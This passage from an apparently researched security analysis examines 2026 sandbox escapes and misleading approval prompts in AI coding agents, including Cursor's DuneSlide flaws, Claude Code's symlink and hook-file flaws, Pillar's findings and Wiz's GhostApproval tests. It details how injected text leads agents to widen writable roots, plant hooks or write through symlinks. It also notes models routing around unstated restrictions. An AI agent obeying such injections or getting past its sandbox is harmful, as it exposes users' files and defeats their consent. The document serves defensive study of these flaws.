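Cursor also allowed the write if it could not determine real(*p*) and the text of *p* began with the workspace path. But the operating system follows a link during the write even if Cursor could not follow it beforehand.

The check therefore failed open. The agent already goes back to asking the user if the sandbox cannot start, and Cursor's developers could have made it do the same when a path did not resolve. Users would have seen extra prompts only for paths whose location Cursor could not determine.

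Anthropic's Filesystem server had also failed open, but there an error handler discarded a correct refusal, whereas in Cursor the path resolution itself failed. Programmers often fall back to the original path when resolution fails, and in most code this is sensible. An editor can still display the original path in its title bar, for example. In a permission check, however, the fallback takes effect exactly when the program has not determined which file it is about to change.

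The invariance test would not catch this error, because *W* stays the same. A developer could test for it by substituting a resolver that always returns an error and confirming that the tool writes nothing without approval. On Linux, the openat2 call would avoid the problem, since a failed lookup leaves the program with no open file to write to. The security company Wiz separately reported another problem with how Cursor handles links.

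### Rejected, reopened and fixed

Ravia's timeline and the dates in the MITRE records give the following history.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Cato reports both flaws to Cursor |
| 23 February | Cursor rejects both reports |
| 26 February | Cato escalates to Cursor's security team, which reopens them |
| 1 April | Cursor confirms that version 3.0 will fix the working-directory flaw |
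| 2 April | Cursor releases version 3.0 |
| 1 June | Cursor confirms that version 3.0 also fixed the path check |
| 4–5 June | The flaws receive their CVE numbers |
| 25 June | GitHub publishes the CVE records |
| 1 July | Cato publishes its account |

Cursor rejected the reports because, according to Ravia, its threat model (the attacks a product is meant to withstand) did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Ravia says the exclusion applied even to a standard, harmless server such as the official one for Linear, a project-tracking service. Ravia's paraphrase is the only public version of Cursor's reason.

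There is a reasonable argument for part of this position. If Ana installs a malicious MCP server, it can damage her files directly, and a sandbox around the agent's commands will not stop it.

But that argument does not cover the Linear server, which passes on text that other people wrote, so anyone who can add to a project's tickets can put text in front of the model. Ravia also names web search results as a source of injected instructions, so the flaws would have mattered even to users with no MCP servers. And Cursor had promised to confine writes to the workspace and a temporary folder, with no exception for commands prompted by an outsider's text.

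The rejection was also inconsistent with Cursor's earlier decisions. In July 2025 the same research group, then part of Aim Security, reported a flaw called CurXecute. A message in a public Slack channel could reach the agent through an ordinary Slack MCP server and lead it to run an attacker's commands. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) reports that Cursor merged a patch the day after the report. Cursor fixed its part of the problem even though its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, treats the injection as "a separate prompt injection vulnerability" that an attacker would have to combine with Cursor's own.

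On 13 February 2026, ten days before the rejection, GitHub published a record of a different sandbox escape in Cursor. MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) describes the attacker as "a malicious agent (ie prompt injection)", so Cursor's sandbox fixes already addressed attacks through prompt injection. Whoever first reviewed Cato's reports probably applied a narrower rule than the security team did, since the security team reopened them after the escalation.

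A vendor may fix a flaw even if it rejects the report. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, August 2026) describes another case in which Cursor fixed a reported flaw in three days and then closed the report as "informative". Anthropic initially gave the same label to Cyata's report on the Git server. Researchers who rely on such labels may conclude that a vendor sees no problem when its developers have already fixed one.

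Cursor took six weeks to release a fix for DuneSlide, and another twelve weeks passed before the CVE records appeared. The delay in publishing gave users time to update before attackers could read the details, but it also left companies still using Cursor 2 without a CVE record showing that the update was urgent. OpenAI had published its Codex advisory the day after its developers committed the fix.

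### Does prompt injection open new inputs to attackers?

Ravia argues that prompt injection exposed code that programmers had not considered open to attack. Ravia says a remote attacker traditionally could not control the working directory of a sandboxed operation, and in most classical software could not create links on a victim's machine.

This overstates the history. In the runc flaw of 2024, whoever built a container image could choose the starting directory of a confined process, and that person could be a remote attacker. Remote attackers could supply links too. The Codex flaw disclosed in August 2025 involved links in a malicious project that a user could download. Developers of container software had been defending against malicious starting directories and links for years.

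Prompt injection reduces what the victim has to accept from the attacker. The runc attack needed a malicious image or a hostile process in a container. With an agent, the attacker only needs to get some text into the model's context, and the model can then write the directory into a tool call or create the link with its ordinary tools. CurXecute supports this part of Ravia's claim, since it began with a chat message. Cyata had made a similar point about Anthropic's Git server.

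But the attacker has less reliable control than in older software. A web server that takes a file name from a visitor receives the name the visitor typed. A prompt injection has to get the model to write the name, and the model may ignore the injection. Ravia gives no success rate for the DuneSlide attacks. Anthropic's benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from a different test and can't be applied to Cursor, but they show how much an attacker's chance of success can depend on the number of attempts.

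The claim also overstates how much the flaws depended on an outsider. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". A model that could not write a file from the project folder might try again from another directory, and Cursor would have made that directory writable. This could happen without an MCP server, a web search or an attacker. Cursor's sandbox would still have failed to provide the protection Ana was promised, so the working-directory flaw needed fixing whatever the threat model included.

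### One mistake, scored 8.6 and 9.3

GitHub issued the CVE numbers for the Codex and Cursor flaws and published a CVSS 4.0 score for each. The Codex flaw received 8.6 (high), and both DuneSlide flaws received 9.3 (critical). NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* shows no competing CVSS 4.0 score from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database.

Cato and the news site SecurityWeek, in *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws*, give 9.8 instead because they use an older version of the scale. *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists both scores, 9.8 for CVSS 3 and 9.3 for CVSS 4.0.

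The two working-directory flaws share nine of the eleven values that determine a CVSS 4.0 base score, including the highest rating for harm to the affected program's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scorers disagreed about the other two, which are the privileges an attacker needs and the user's involvement. The table also includes two other Cursor sandbox flaws fixed in version 3.0, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) and Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026).

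| Flaw | Attack vector | Special conditions | Privileges needed | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, working directory | network | none | low | passive | 8.6 |
| Cursor, working directory | network | none | none | none | 9.3 |
| Cursor, path check | network | none | none | none | 9.3 |
| Cursor, commands set by a project (CVE-2026-48124) | local | none | none | passive | 8.5 |
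| Cursor, privileged containers (CVE-2026-73218) | network | present | none | passive | 7.7 |

Rapid7 (2023) explains that "privileges required" refers to the privileges an attacker needs before attempting the exploit. Someone who plants instructions on a web page needs no account on Ana's computer, so "none" seems right for both working-directory flaws. The "low" for Codex would make sense if the scorer counted the model as the attacker, because the model must already be able to run commands in the sandbox. Neither record includes a reason for its rating.

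The Codex score is more convincing on user interaction. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* describes passive interaction as typically involuntary, with no conscious decision by the user, and gives a routine login as an example. Ana's request to fix a failing test fits this description if it leads the agent to a poisoned page. The user still has to enter a prompt, although Cato calls the attacks "zero-click" and the Cursor records mention no interaction "beyond a benign prompt".

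If both flaws were scored "none" for privileges and "passive" for interaction, the CVSS 4.0 formula would give each 8.7, which is high but not critical. A company that patches critical flaws first would then have had no reason to treat the same error as more urgent in Cursor than in Codex.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds its own assessments to CVE records, and those for Codex and Cursor also differ on whether an attacker could automate the attack. GCVE's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) lists CISA's answer as "no" for Codex, while the MITRE record lists "yes" for Cursor. In both cases CISA recorded no known exploitation and "total" technical impact.

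Scorers disagree about the severity of the sandbox escape from February 2026. MITRE's record gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1, based on a complex attack and high privileges. The NVD's own score for the same description, reproduced by Intruder, is 9.9, based on a simple attack and low privileges. These scales were designed for attackers who act on a program directly, and scorers have no settled way to account for a model that acts on an attacker's text. The base score also excludes the chance that the model will ignore the text.

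### What the weakness classes leave out

CVE records also classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of programming mistakes. GitHub's record lists the Codex flaw under CWE-20, improper input validation, and the Cursor flaw under CWE-22, path traversal. A search for past cases under either class would find only one of the two.

CWE-20 is a poor fit for Codex, whose repair did not rely on validating the model's directory. CWE-22 covers paths that lead out of a fixed folder, but in Cursor's case the folder itself changed. If the model named /home/ana/taxes as the working directory and the command wrote a file there, the write stayed inside the limits the sandbox was enforcing. CWE-22 describes where the file ended up relative to Ana's project, but not how the limits came to include /home/ana/taxes.

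Blocking ".." or comparing prefixes would not help if the model supplied an ordinary absolute path and Cursor added it to the writable list before any comparison. A developer who took the label literally might still try either fix.

Cursor's path-check flaw is classified as CWE-59, link following. This category fits better, since the harm did come from a link, but it would apply equally to a program that never checked for links. Cursor did try to resolve links before writing, and its mistake was to continue when resolution failed.

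The list has closer matches in CWE-15, which covers outside control of a system or configuration setting, and CWE-636, which covers programs that fail open. Adding these labels would direct developers to the faulty decisions. But even CWE-15 would not fully describe the working-directory flaws, because it does not specify that the party who controls the setting is the one it is supposed to confine.

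## Files and links made inside the sandbox and acted on outside it, 2026

A flaw in Claude Code let the agent write outside the project even though the list of places where a command could write was correct and the operating system enforced it. In the working-directory flaws in Codex and Cursor, by contrast, the model could change that list. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* explains that neither a sandboxed command nor the part of Claude Code outside the sandbox could write outside the project on its own, but together they could write to arbitrary locations. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and GitHub published the record in April 2026.

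### A link from inside, a write from outside

Claude Code runs shell commands inside its sandbox and file-editing tools outside it. Before the fix, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside the workspace. The sandbox permitted this because the link itself was in the workspace. If the model then used a file tool to write to a path that passed through the link, the tool wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

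Suppose a command in shop creates a link called archive that leads to /home/ana/taxes.

| Program | Path it uses | What it changes | Where the change is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandboxed command | /home/ana/shop/archive | creates the link | shop |
| file tool | /home/ana/shop/archive/notes.txt | writes a file | taxes |

The command could not have written notes.txt itself, because the kernel would have followed the link to taxes, which was outside the writable set. The file tool would have needed Ana's approval if the model had given the path as /home/ana/taxes/notes.txt. Cursor's path-check flaw also involved a link, but there the harness tried to resolve the path and carried on when that failed.

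Each part of Claude Code appears to have followed a reasonable rule, but the rules did not fit together. Let real*ₛ*(*p*) be the location that a path *p* denotes when the file system is in state *s*. The sandbox guaranteed that every write by a command landed in below(*R*). Judging by its behavior, the file tool could guarantee the same only if

real*ₛ*(*p*) ∈ below(*R*) for every path *p* that appears to be in shop.

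This condition holds in a project with no links leading out. But a sandboxed command can change *s*, and nothing requires the command to keep the condition true. Before relying on both guarantees together, a developer has to either change the file tool so that it no longer needs the condition or show that no permitted command can break it.

The public records don't show which of these Anthropic did. NVD describes the flaw as a failure to stop sandboxed processes from creating such links, but forbidding links is the harder option. Garfinkel found that processes can get around such a ban, and a downloaded project may contain links before the agent runs its first command.

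Changing the file tool works wherever the link came from. The tool can resolve the path and ask Ana before writing to anything outside shop. The path could still change between the check and the write, so preventing that requires a confined lookup, such as openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH.

Separate tests of the sandbox and the file tool could both pass, and so could the invariance test, since *W* never changes. A developer has to test the two in sequence by letting a sandboxed command create a link in a scratch project, then checking that the file tool won't write through the link without approval.

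### Why the flaw scored both 10.0 and 7.7

OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists the flaw at 10.0 (critical) on CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 (high) on CVSS 4.0. According to GCVE (2026), NIST assigned the 10.0 and GitHub the 7.7.

Most of the gap comes from their judgments about the flaw, because CVSS 4.0 also gives 10.0 when every value is the most severe. GitHub chose milder values in three areas, and each lowered the score.

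| Values used | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|
| most severe throughout | 10.0 |
| the same, but with no harm to other systems | 9.3 |
| the same, but also with passive user interaction | 8.7 |
| the same, but also with special conditions for the attack | 7.7 |

NIST's rating of harm to other systems is better supported than GitHub's. NIST marked the flaw's scope as "changed", which means that a fault in one component can damage something beyond it. A sandbox escape fits that description because a sandbox is meant to separate a command from the rest of the computer. GitHub's value makes sense only if Claude Code and everything its user can reach count as a single system.

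On user interaction, GitHub's "passive" is more accurate than NIST's "none", for the same reason as in the Codex case.

The special conditions GitHub recorded are harder to assess. GitHub may have meant the need to get untrusted content into the model's context, which the record mentions. But it recorded none for the two DuneSlide flaws in Cursor, which also relied on prompt injection. The scales do differ on this point. CVSS 3.1 has no separate field for such conditions, so NIST could have reflected them only by rating the attack as more complex.

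NIST's CVSS 3.1 score would have been 8.8 if NIST had agreed with GitHub about user interaction and effects on other systems. Another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-25725, has received both scores. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* lists it at 10.0 on CVSS 3.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists it at 8.8.

These differences in severity rating can affect how quickly a company installs an update. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) shows only the critical score, while GitHub's advisory labels the same flaw high. Neither rating measures how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. GCVE also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model, which in June 2026 put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.17%. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public. Automatic updates had probably protected most users by then.

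### A settings file that did not exist yet

CVE-2026-25725, made public in February 2026, involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, such as the start of a session. Users define hooks in settings files, and Claude Code runs them outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

A project can have two of these files, one that developers share and one for a user's own settings. According to GitLab, the bubblewrap version of the sandbox made the user's file read-only but did not protect the shared file if it was missing when Claude Code started. Because the folder for the shared file was writable, a sandboxed command could create the file and define hooks in it, which Claude Code would run after a restart.

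The commands that later ran at startup depended on a file the agent could create. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

Bubblewrap normally makes a file read-only by mounting it into the command's view of the file system, which doesn't work if the file doesn't exist. Seatbelt's rules refer to paths and can cover one where no file exists yet, which may be why the advisory mentions only bubblewrap.

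According to Claude Code's current documentation, the sandbox on Linux avoids this by putting an empty, read-only placeholder wherever a protected file is missing, then removing it when the sandboxed command finishes. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session before this clean-up, the placeholders remain and Claude Code can't save settings at those paths. Since version 2.1.257, a diagnostic command has helped users find them.

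Asking whether the user trusts a project does not solve the problem either. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a hook from a downloaded project before asking "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading the project's settings. But when Ana says she trusts shop, she can't take into account a settings file that a command creates an hour later.

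### A worktree mistaken for Git's own data

Git can create a worktree, an extra checkout of a repository in its own folder, so a developer can work on two versions of a project at once. Git normally keeps the repository's history and settings in a folder called .git, and some of those settings name programs for Git to run.

From version 2.1.38, Claude Code allowed worktrees named .git and could move to worktrees outside the sandbox's context. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes how this could make Git treat the wrong directory as the one holding its data. By combining this with links and a setting that starts a helper program, an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside Seatbelt's restrictions. The user first had to download a malicious repository containing injected instructions and run Claude Code on it.

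In this case, Git later selected a directory to treat as its own data, and therefore a helper program to start, based on names and links that the agent could create. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists the same severity score, 7.7, and the same values as for the earlier link flaw.

Git can recognize a repository by its contents as well as by the folder name .git, so protecting only a folder with that name would not be enough. Claude Code's sandbox now denies writes to the files that would make the top level of the working directory itself a repository. On Linux, it deletes some of these files if they appear while a command is running.

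Worktrees also make it harder to deny access to all of Git's files. A worktree shares the main repository's Git data, so a command has to write there to commit a change. Claude Code permits this but keeps the shared hooks and settings read-only. Some ordinary Git operations still fail because they need to replace a protected file, so the user has to run them outside the sandbox.

The affected versions begin at 2.1.38, so the worktree flaw came from a change to Claude Code made well after Anthropic fixed the settings file in 2.1.2. A later license had similarly made Tymshare's compiler unsafe. When developers add a feature that runs outside the sandbox, they need to check which of its inputs a sandboxed command could create.

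### Pillar's seven findings

Researchers at Pillar Security, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, looked for similar problems in four products from three vendors. These were Cursor, Codex, and Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, and code editor, Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the researchers found and reproduced escapes in all four over several months. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, rather than break the sandbox directly.

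They sort their seven findings into four types.

| Type of failure | Findings | Products | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox rules that allow anything not on a list | 1 | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| project settings that can run programs | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of the other |
| commands that skip approval because of their name | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
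| a privileged background service the agent can contact | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | fixed, according to Pillar |

The summary best fits the four findings about project settings. In the others, the agent used a feature that the sandbox had failed to block, a command that the harness wrongly considered harmless, or a service that did the work for it. "Almost every case" is therefore fair only if "treat as safe" is read broadly. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* simplifies the summary further by describing an agent that writes a file for an outside program to run.

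One of the Cursor findings, CVE-2026-48124, closely resembles Claude Code's settings-file flaw. Cursor could read hooks written for Claude Code from a settings file in the project. According to NVD, it could run them without dedicated approval, even if the agent had created the file. The agent could therefore choose which commands ran at the end of its turn by writing that file. Unlike the Claude Code flaw, this one did not require a restart.

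The settings file belonged to Claude Code, another vendor's product. Claude Code's developers had reason to protect it in their own sandbox, but a sandbox designed only around Cursor's files could easily miss it. Whenever a program outside the sandbox starts reading a new kind of settings file, the list of protected files has to grow too. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0, which also fixed DuneSlide.

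OpenAI treated the Codex finding as a high-severity bug and fixed it in version 0.95.0. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality, but lowered their severity because an attack would be difficult. The attacker would have to trick the developer or rely on the developer trusting a repository that contained injected instructions. The Next Web, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either vulnerability.

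Google's reasoning is about how often an attack would succeed, and Pillar did not publish success rates that could settle this. But developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories. The difficulty of an attack may justify a lower severity rating, but it doesn't explain leaving the sandbox open.

The findings show that the problem affects more than one vendor, but not how common it is, because Pillar reported the attempts that worked and not how often a sandbox blocked one. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that Cymulate had already described a similar method earlier in 2026, in which a program outside the sandbox runs settings created inside it.

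Cohen and colleagues conclude that if an agent can write the future inputs of other systems, "it was never sandboxed in the first place". Taken literally, this would mean that no coding agent can be sandboxed, because its job is to write code that other programs will run. But a sandbox that confines writes to the shop directory still stops a command from directly deleting Ana's tax files.

### A larger reach without a larger boundary

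Let *q*₁ to *qₖ* be the programs outside the sandbox that take instructions from files in *W*, and let *O*(*q*) be everything that program *q* can write. At worst, the agent can affect

*W* ∪ *O*(*q*₁) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*qₖ*).

The working-directory flaws in Codex and Cursor changed *W*. In the Claude Code cases and Cursor's hook flaw, *W* stayed the same, but at least one *O*(*q*) was much larger. One such program is enough, because a hook that runs with Ana's rights can write to all her files, and those files may contain instructions for more programs.

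The two problems are independent, so fixing one does not fix the other. OpenAI had tied Codex's writable root to the session's directory in September 2025, but Pillar later found other ways out of the sandbox. Making every settings file in shop read-only would not have stopped Codex from treating /home/ana/taxes as the writable root when the model named it.

A second boundary around the whole harness helps with both. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine if users want its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers behind the same boundary as its commands. If Ana gives the virtual machine access only to shop, a mistake in the inner sandbox's writable root can't expose taxes, because taxes isn't there. Any hook the agent creates also runs inside the virtual machine.

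This works only for programs inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork at first ran entirely in a virtual machine, but Anthropic moved the main agent program out because the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It also moved out local MCP servers, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic believes moving the agent program weakened security only minimally, since the code Claude runs is still confined. But any outside program that opens files in the shared folder must again check for links and treat the contents as untrusted. The same applies to Ana's code editor, which may automatically load settings from shop.

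Asking the user to approve any action that would give the agent more authority also addresses both problems. Ana would have to approve a new writable folder before a command could use it, and a new hook before any program could run it. Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval when an agent creates or changes automation outside the sandbox. Such changes should be much rarer than ordinary commands, so the prompts need not cause the fatigue that led vendors to adopt sandboxes. The prompts must identify the real file, because a link can hide it from the user.

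The harness needs to record where each directory and file came from to determine when to ask Ana. It can then accept a directory as a boundary only if Ana supplied it, not the model. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar distinction for files, with separate records for those created by the user, the downloaded project and the agent. But files are harder to classify because Ana and the agent often edit the same one. If the agent changes two lines of a build file that Ana wrote, the harness can ask her to review them before it runs the build, but not before she runs it herself.

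## Approval prompts that showed the wrong file, and the dispute over responsibility

An approval prompt can protect Ana only if it names the file the harness will change. In 2026 two security companies each tested six coding agents and found that a link in a downloaded project could defeat this protection, often because the prompt named the link and not its target. Some vendors fixed the problem, while others answered that a user who trusts a project and approves an action is responsible for the result.

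Approval is meant to cover exceptions to the sandbox's writable set and tools that run outside the sandbox. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a simple version on a scientific computing platform, where agents edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory.

Suppose shop contains a link called summary.txt that points to /home/ana/taxes/notes.txt, and the model asks to edit summary.txt. If the prompt shows only that name, Ana believes she is approving a change to a project file, but the harness treats her approval as permission to write in taxes. The invariance test detects no problem because approvals count as part of the user's input *u*, which now includes a permission Ana never meant to give.

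### What six assistants displayed, and when they wrote

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports tests on six assistants. According to IT Brew, Wiz researcher Maor Dokhanian described the discovery. The test project contained a link that had the name of an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project. The project also included instructions for the agent to update the settings file.

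| Product | What the user saw | When it wrote | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | a question naming the link | after approval | report rejected, but newer versions warn |
| Cursor | a proposed change naming the link | after approval | fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | a permission request naming the link | after approval | fixed on 22 May, CVE undecided |
| Amazon Q Developer | an undo button | before the button appeared | fixed on 27 May |
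| Windsurf | accept and reject buttons | before the buttons appeared | acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | no request | without asking | acknowledged, no fix announced |

Only the first three products showed a prompt that named the wrong file. Augment wrote through the link without asking for approval. It also read through a link and displayed fake cloud credentials that Wiz had placed outside the project.

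Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and then let the user reverse the change, so even a prompt with the correct path would have come too late. Undo is reasonable for edits inside shop, where Ana can review a change before she runs anything, but outside shop another program may act on the changed file before she has read the message.

In several tests the model noticed the problem. Claude Code's displayed reasoning described the file as a link to Claude's settings, but the approval prompt showed only the link's name. Wiz therefore classifies the flaw as both link following and CWE-451, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information. A harness shouldn't depend on the model to notice such links, since ordinary code can resolve them.

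AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes Amazon's flaw, CVE-2026-12958, to a missing link check in the language server. This is a background program that Amazon Q's editor plugins share. Version 1.69.0 fixed the flaw, and most installations update automatically. AWS lists no workaround for older versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the flaw high, at 8.5 on CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 on the older scale. AWS mentions only the link check, so the fix may have changed where Amazon Q can write without changing when it asks for approval.

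Google, one of the vendors tested, owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. Wiz praises Google's response to the report but also rates the Antigravity flaw as critical.

### A copy command with a misleading destination

Six weeks earlier, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) had described a similar attack that used shell commands. Its researcher, Rony Utevsky, tested the terminal agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, the related Antigravity CLI, Cursor CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and Codex CLI. All were vulnerable to the same sequence.

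1. Instructions in a downloaded project lead the agent to request what looks like a routine file copy.
2. The user approves the copy command shown in the prompt.
3. The destination is a link to the agent's own settings, so the copy overwrites them.
4. After a restart, the agent launches a program named in the new settings, with the user's full rights.

The prompt in this attack accurately shows the command that will run, but the command's text doesn't reveal which file will change. A shell copy bypassed the warnings that some of these agents' own editing tools give about sensitive files.

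Some agents keep their settings inside the project, so checking whether a link leaves the project is not enough either. Copilot CLI warned about links that led outside the project, though it didn't show their real targets, and gave no warning about links to settings inside it. A sandbox that keeps the settings read-only would stop the copy, provided the approved command still runs inside the sandbox.

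On automated build servers, agents often run with all actions approved in advance. The attack then works without a click, so a vendor can't argue that a user decided to allow the copy.

Google declined Adversa's report, saying that users would be attacking themselves. OpenAI called the attack theoretical and pointed out that the user approves the copy. Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope, and Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa published its account.

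Claude Code's prompts nevertheless changed soon afterwards. Adversa says the new version shows the real destination and calls this the most valuable fix a vendor can make, but its own comparison of two consecutive versions is less favorable.

| Where the link leads | Version 2.1.128 | Version 2.1.129 |
|---|---|---|
| tool settings in the project | no warning | warning that names only the link |
| Claude Code's settings folder in the project | no warning | warning that names the folder |
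| Claude Code's settings for the whole account | no warning | warning with the real path |
| another sensitive file outside the project | the link's folder | the real folder, but only in the "always allow" option |

The full path appeared in one of four cases. In the last case, a user who chose the ordinary "yes" could easily miss where the write would go. Adversa therefore lists 2.1.129 as a partial fix.

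### Trusting a project and approving an edit

Wiz had reported its finding to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic answered the next day that the scenario was outside its threat model and closed the report as "informative". Users must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts a session there, and in Wiz's scenario the user had also approved the edit.

A serious argument for this position is that a hostile project can harm Ana in ways that no file prompt would reveal. For example, if she runs its tests outside a sandbox, they can do anything she can. With the trust question, the vendor asks her to judge the project as a whole because it cannot judge every file for her, and it could not keep a promise to take responsibility for hostile projects. The approval prompt then gives her a second chance to stop. Links also have ordinary uses, and Anthropic's reward program for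 security reports excludes links used to get around permission prompts. Adversa thinks this exclusion covers links that developers create on their own machines, not links that arrive in a stranger's project, but concedes that the program's wording supports either reading.

Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a settings file in the project but the agent writes to a different file, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Ana cannot correct for this by reading more carefully, because the prompt doesn't show which file the agent will actually write to.

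Ana's answer to the trust question doesn't count as approval of this write, because she said only that she trusted shop and decided nothing about taxes. If that answer had settled every later write, Claude Code would have had no reason to ask about this one.

AWS accepts some responsibility for what happens after a user trusts a project. The other flaw in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, let commands in a project's configuration run automatically, but only after the user had trusted the workspace. AWS still gave it a CVE number and fixed it.

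Wiz's appeal to other vendors is weaker. It writes that most of them treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own count only three of the six had. Two of those three, Google and Cursor, also rejected Adversa's report, though Cursor did so because it already knew of the underlying flaw.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise safety in a hostile project, but a poor defense of a prompt that names the wrong file, because the vendor can correct the name with a simple lookup and the user can't. Whether such a prompt deserves a CVE number or a reward depends on the rules of each vendor's program.

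### Was the warning already there?

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic sent Wiz a different answer. It said that, after an internal review, it had added a link warning to Claude Code's edit and write prompts in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. An earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

Wiz published this statement but still lists version 2.1.42, which came after 2.1.32, as affected. It says versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user. The two accounts conflict unless the warning in 2.1.32 missed the kind of link Wiz used, or Wiz overlooked the warning or recorded the wrong version. Adversa's tests don't settle this, because they copied files through the shell and Anthropic's statement covers only edits and writes.

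Release notes make the first explanation plausible. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) says that version 2.1.49, released on 19 February, made prompts about path safety give the reason for a restriction instead of "a bare prompt with no context", so some prompts in 2.1.42 may have lacked an explanation. The release after 2.1.68 fixed another link problem that let Claude Code create files outside the working directory through a linked folder when the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits.

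Anyone with the old releases could check Anthropic's date by opening Wiz's test project in versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 and recording the whole prompt each time. If the date is right, Anthropic first answered Wiz by defending a kind of prompt that its developers had already decided to improve.

### Would users refuse if they saw the real path?

Wiz's argument matters in practice only if Ana would refuse after seeing the real path. The closest studies suggest that better information helps, but that many people would still approve.

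*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 32% said they check the file named in a request. A misleading link defeats this check, so showing the resolved path should help these users most. It would do little for the 21% who said they approve by default. The two groups may overlap, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

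Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved 97.1% of permission requests in a one-week sample. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests were probably harmless.

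Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested different prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces and asked each person to judge six harmless and six harmful requests from an agent.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
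| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| the same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt showed the exact arguments, but they still approved more than two in five. The requests concerned email, documents and purchasing, not links. With a link, the exact argument is the misleading name, so the prompt would have to show the resolved path instead. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than Ana would be on an ordinary day.

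Users may also approve an action that exceeds the agent's task when the prompt describes it accurately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. In the group that had set standing rules in advance, 148 such actions went through, and users had individually approved 133 of them.

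In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) exposed 303 people to agents that attackers had manipulated, and only 8.6% perceived the attack. They conclude that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and take little effort to verify. The real path in Claude Code's "always allow" option doesn't interrupt the user and isn't easy to verify. A prompt that displays the real path and labels it as outside shop would meet both conditions.

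Researchers could settle the question by giving developers ordinary work with an agent and including one request to write through a misleading link. One group would see the link's name, another the resolved path, and a third the resolved path with a warning that it leads outside the project. Researchers would compare how many people in each group refused, and how many also refused a legitimate link. Each person could face the misleading link only once, since a second would make them suspicious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Hossain and colleagues found between a description and exact arguments, a comparison of two groups would need roughly 285 people in each.

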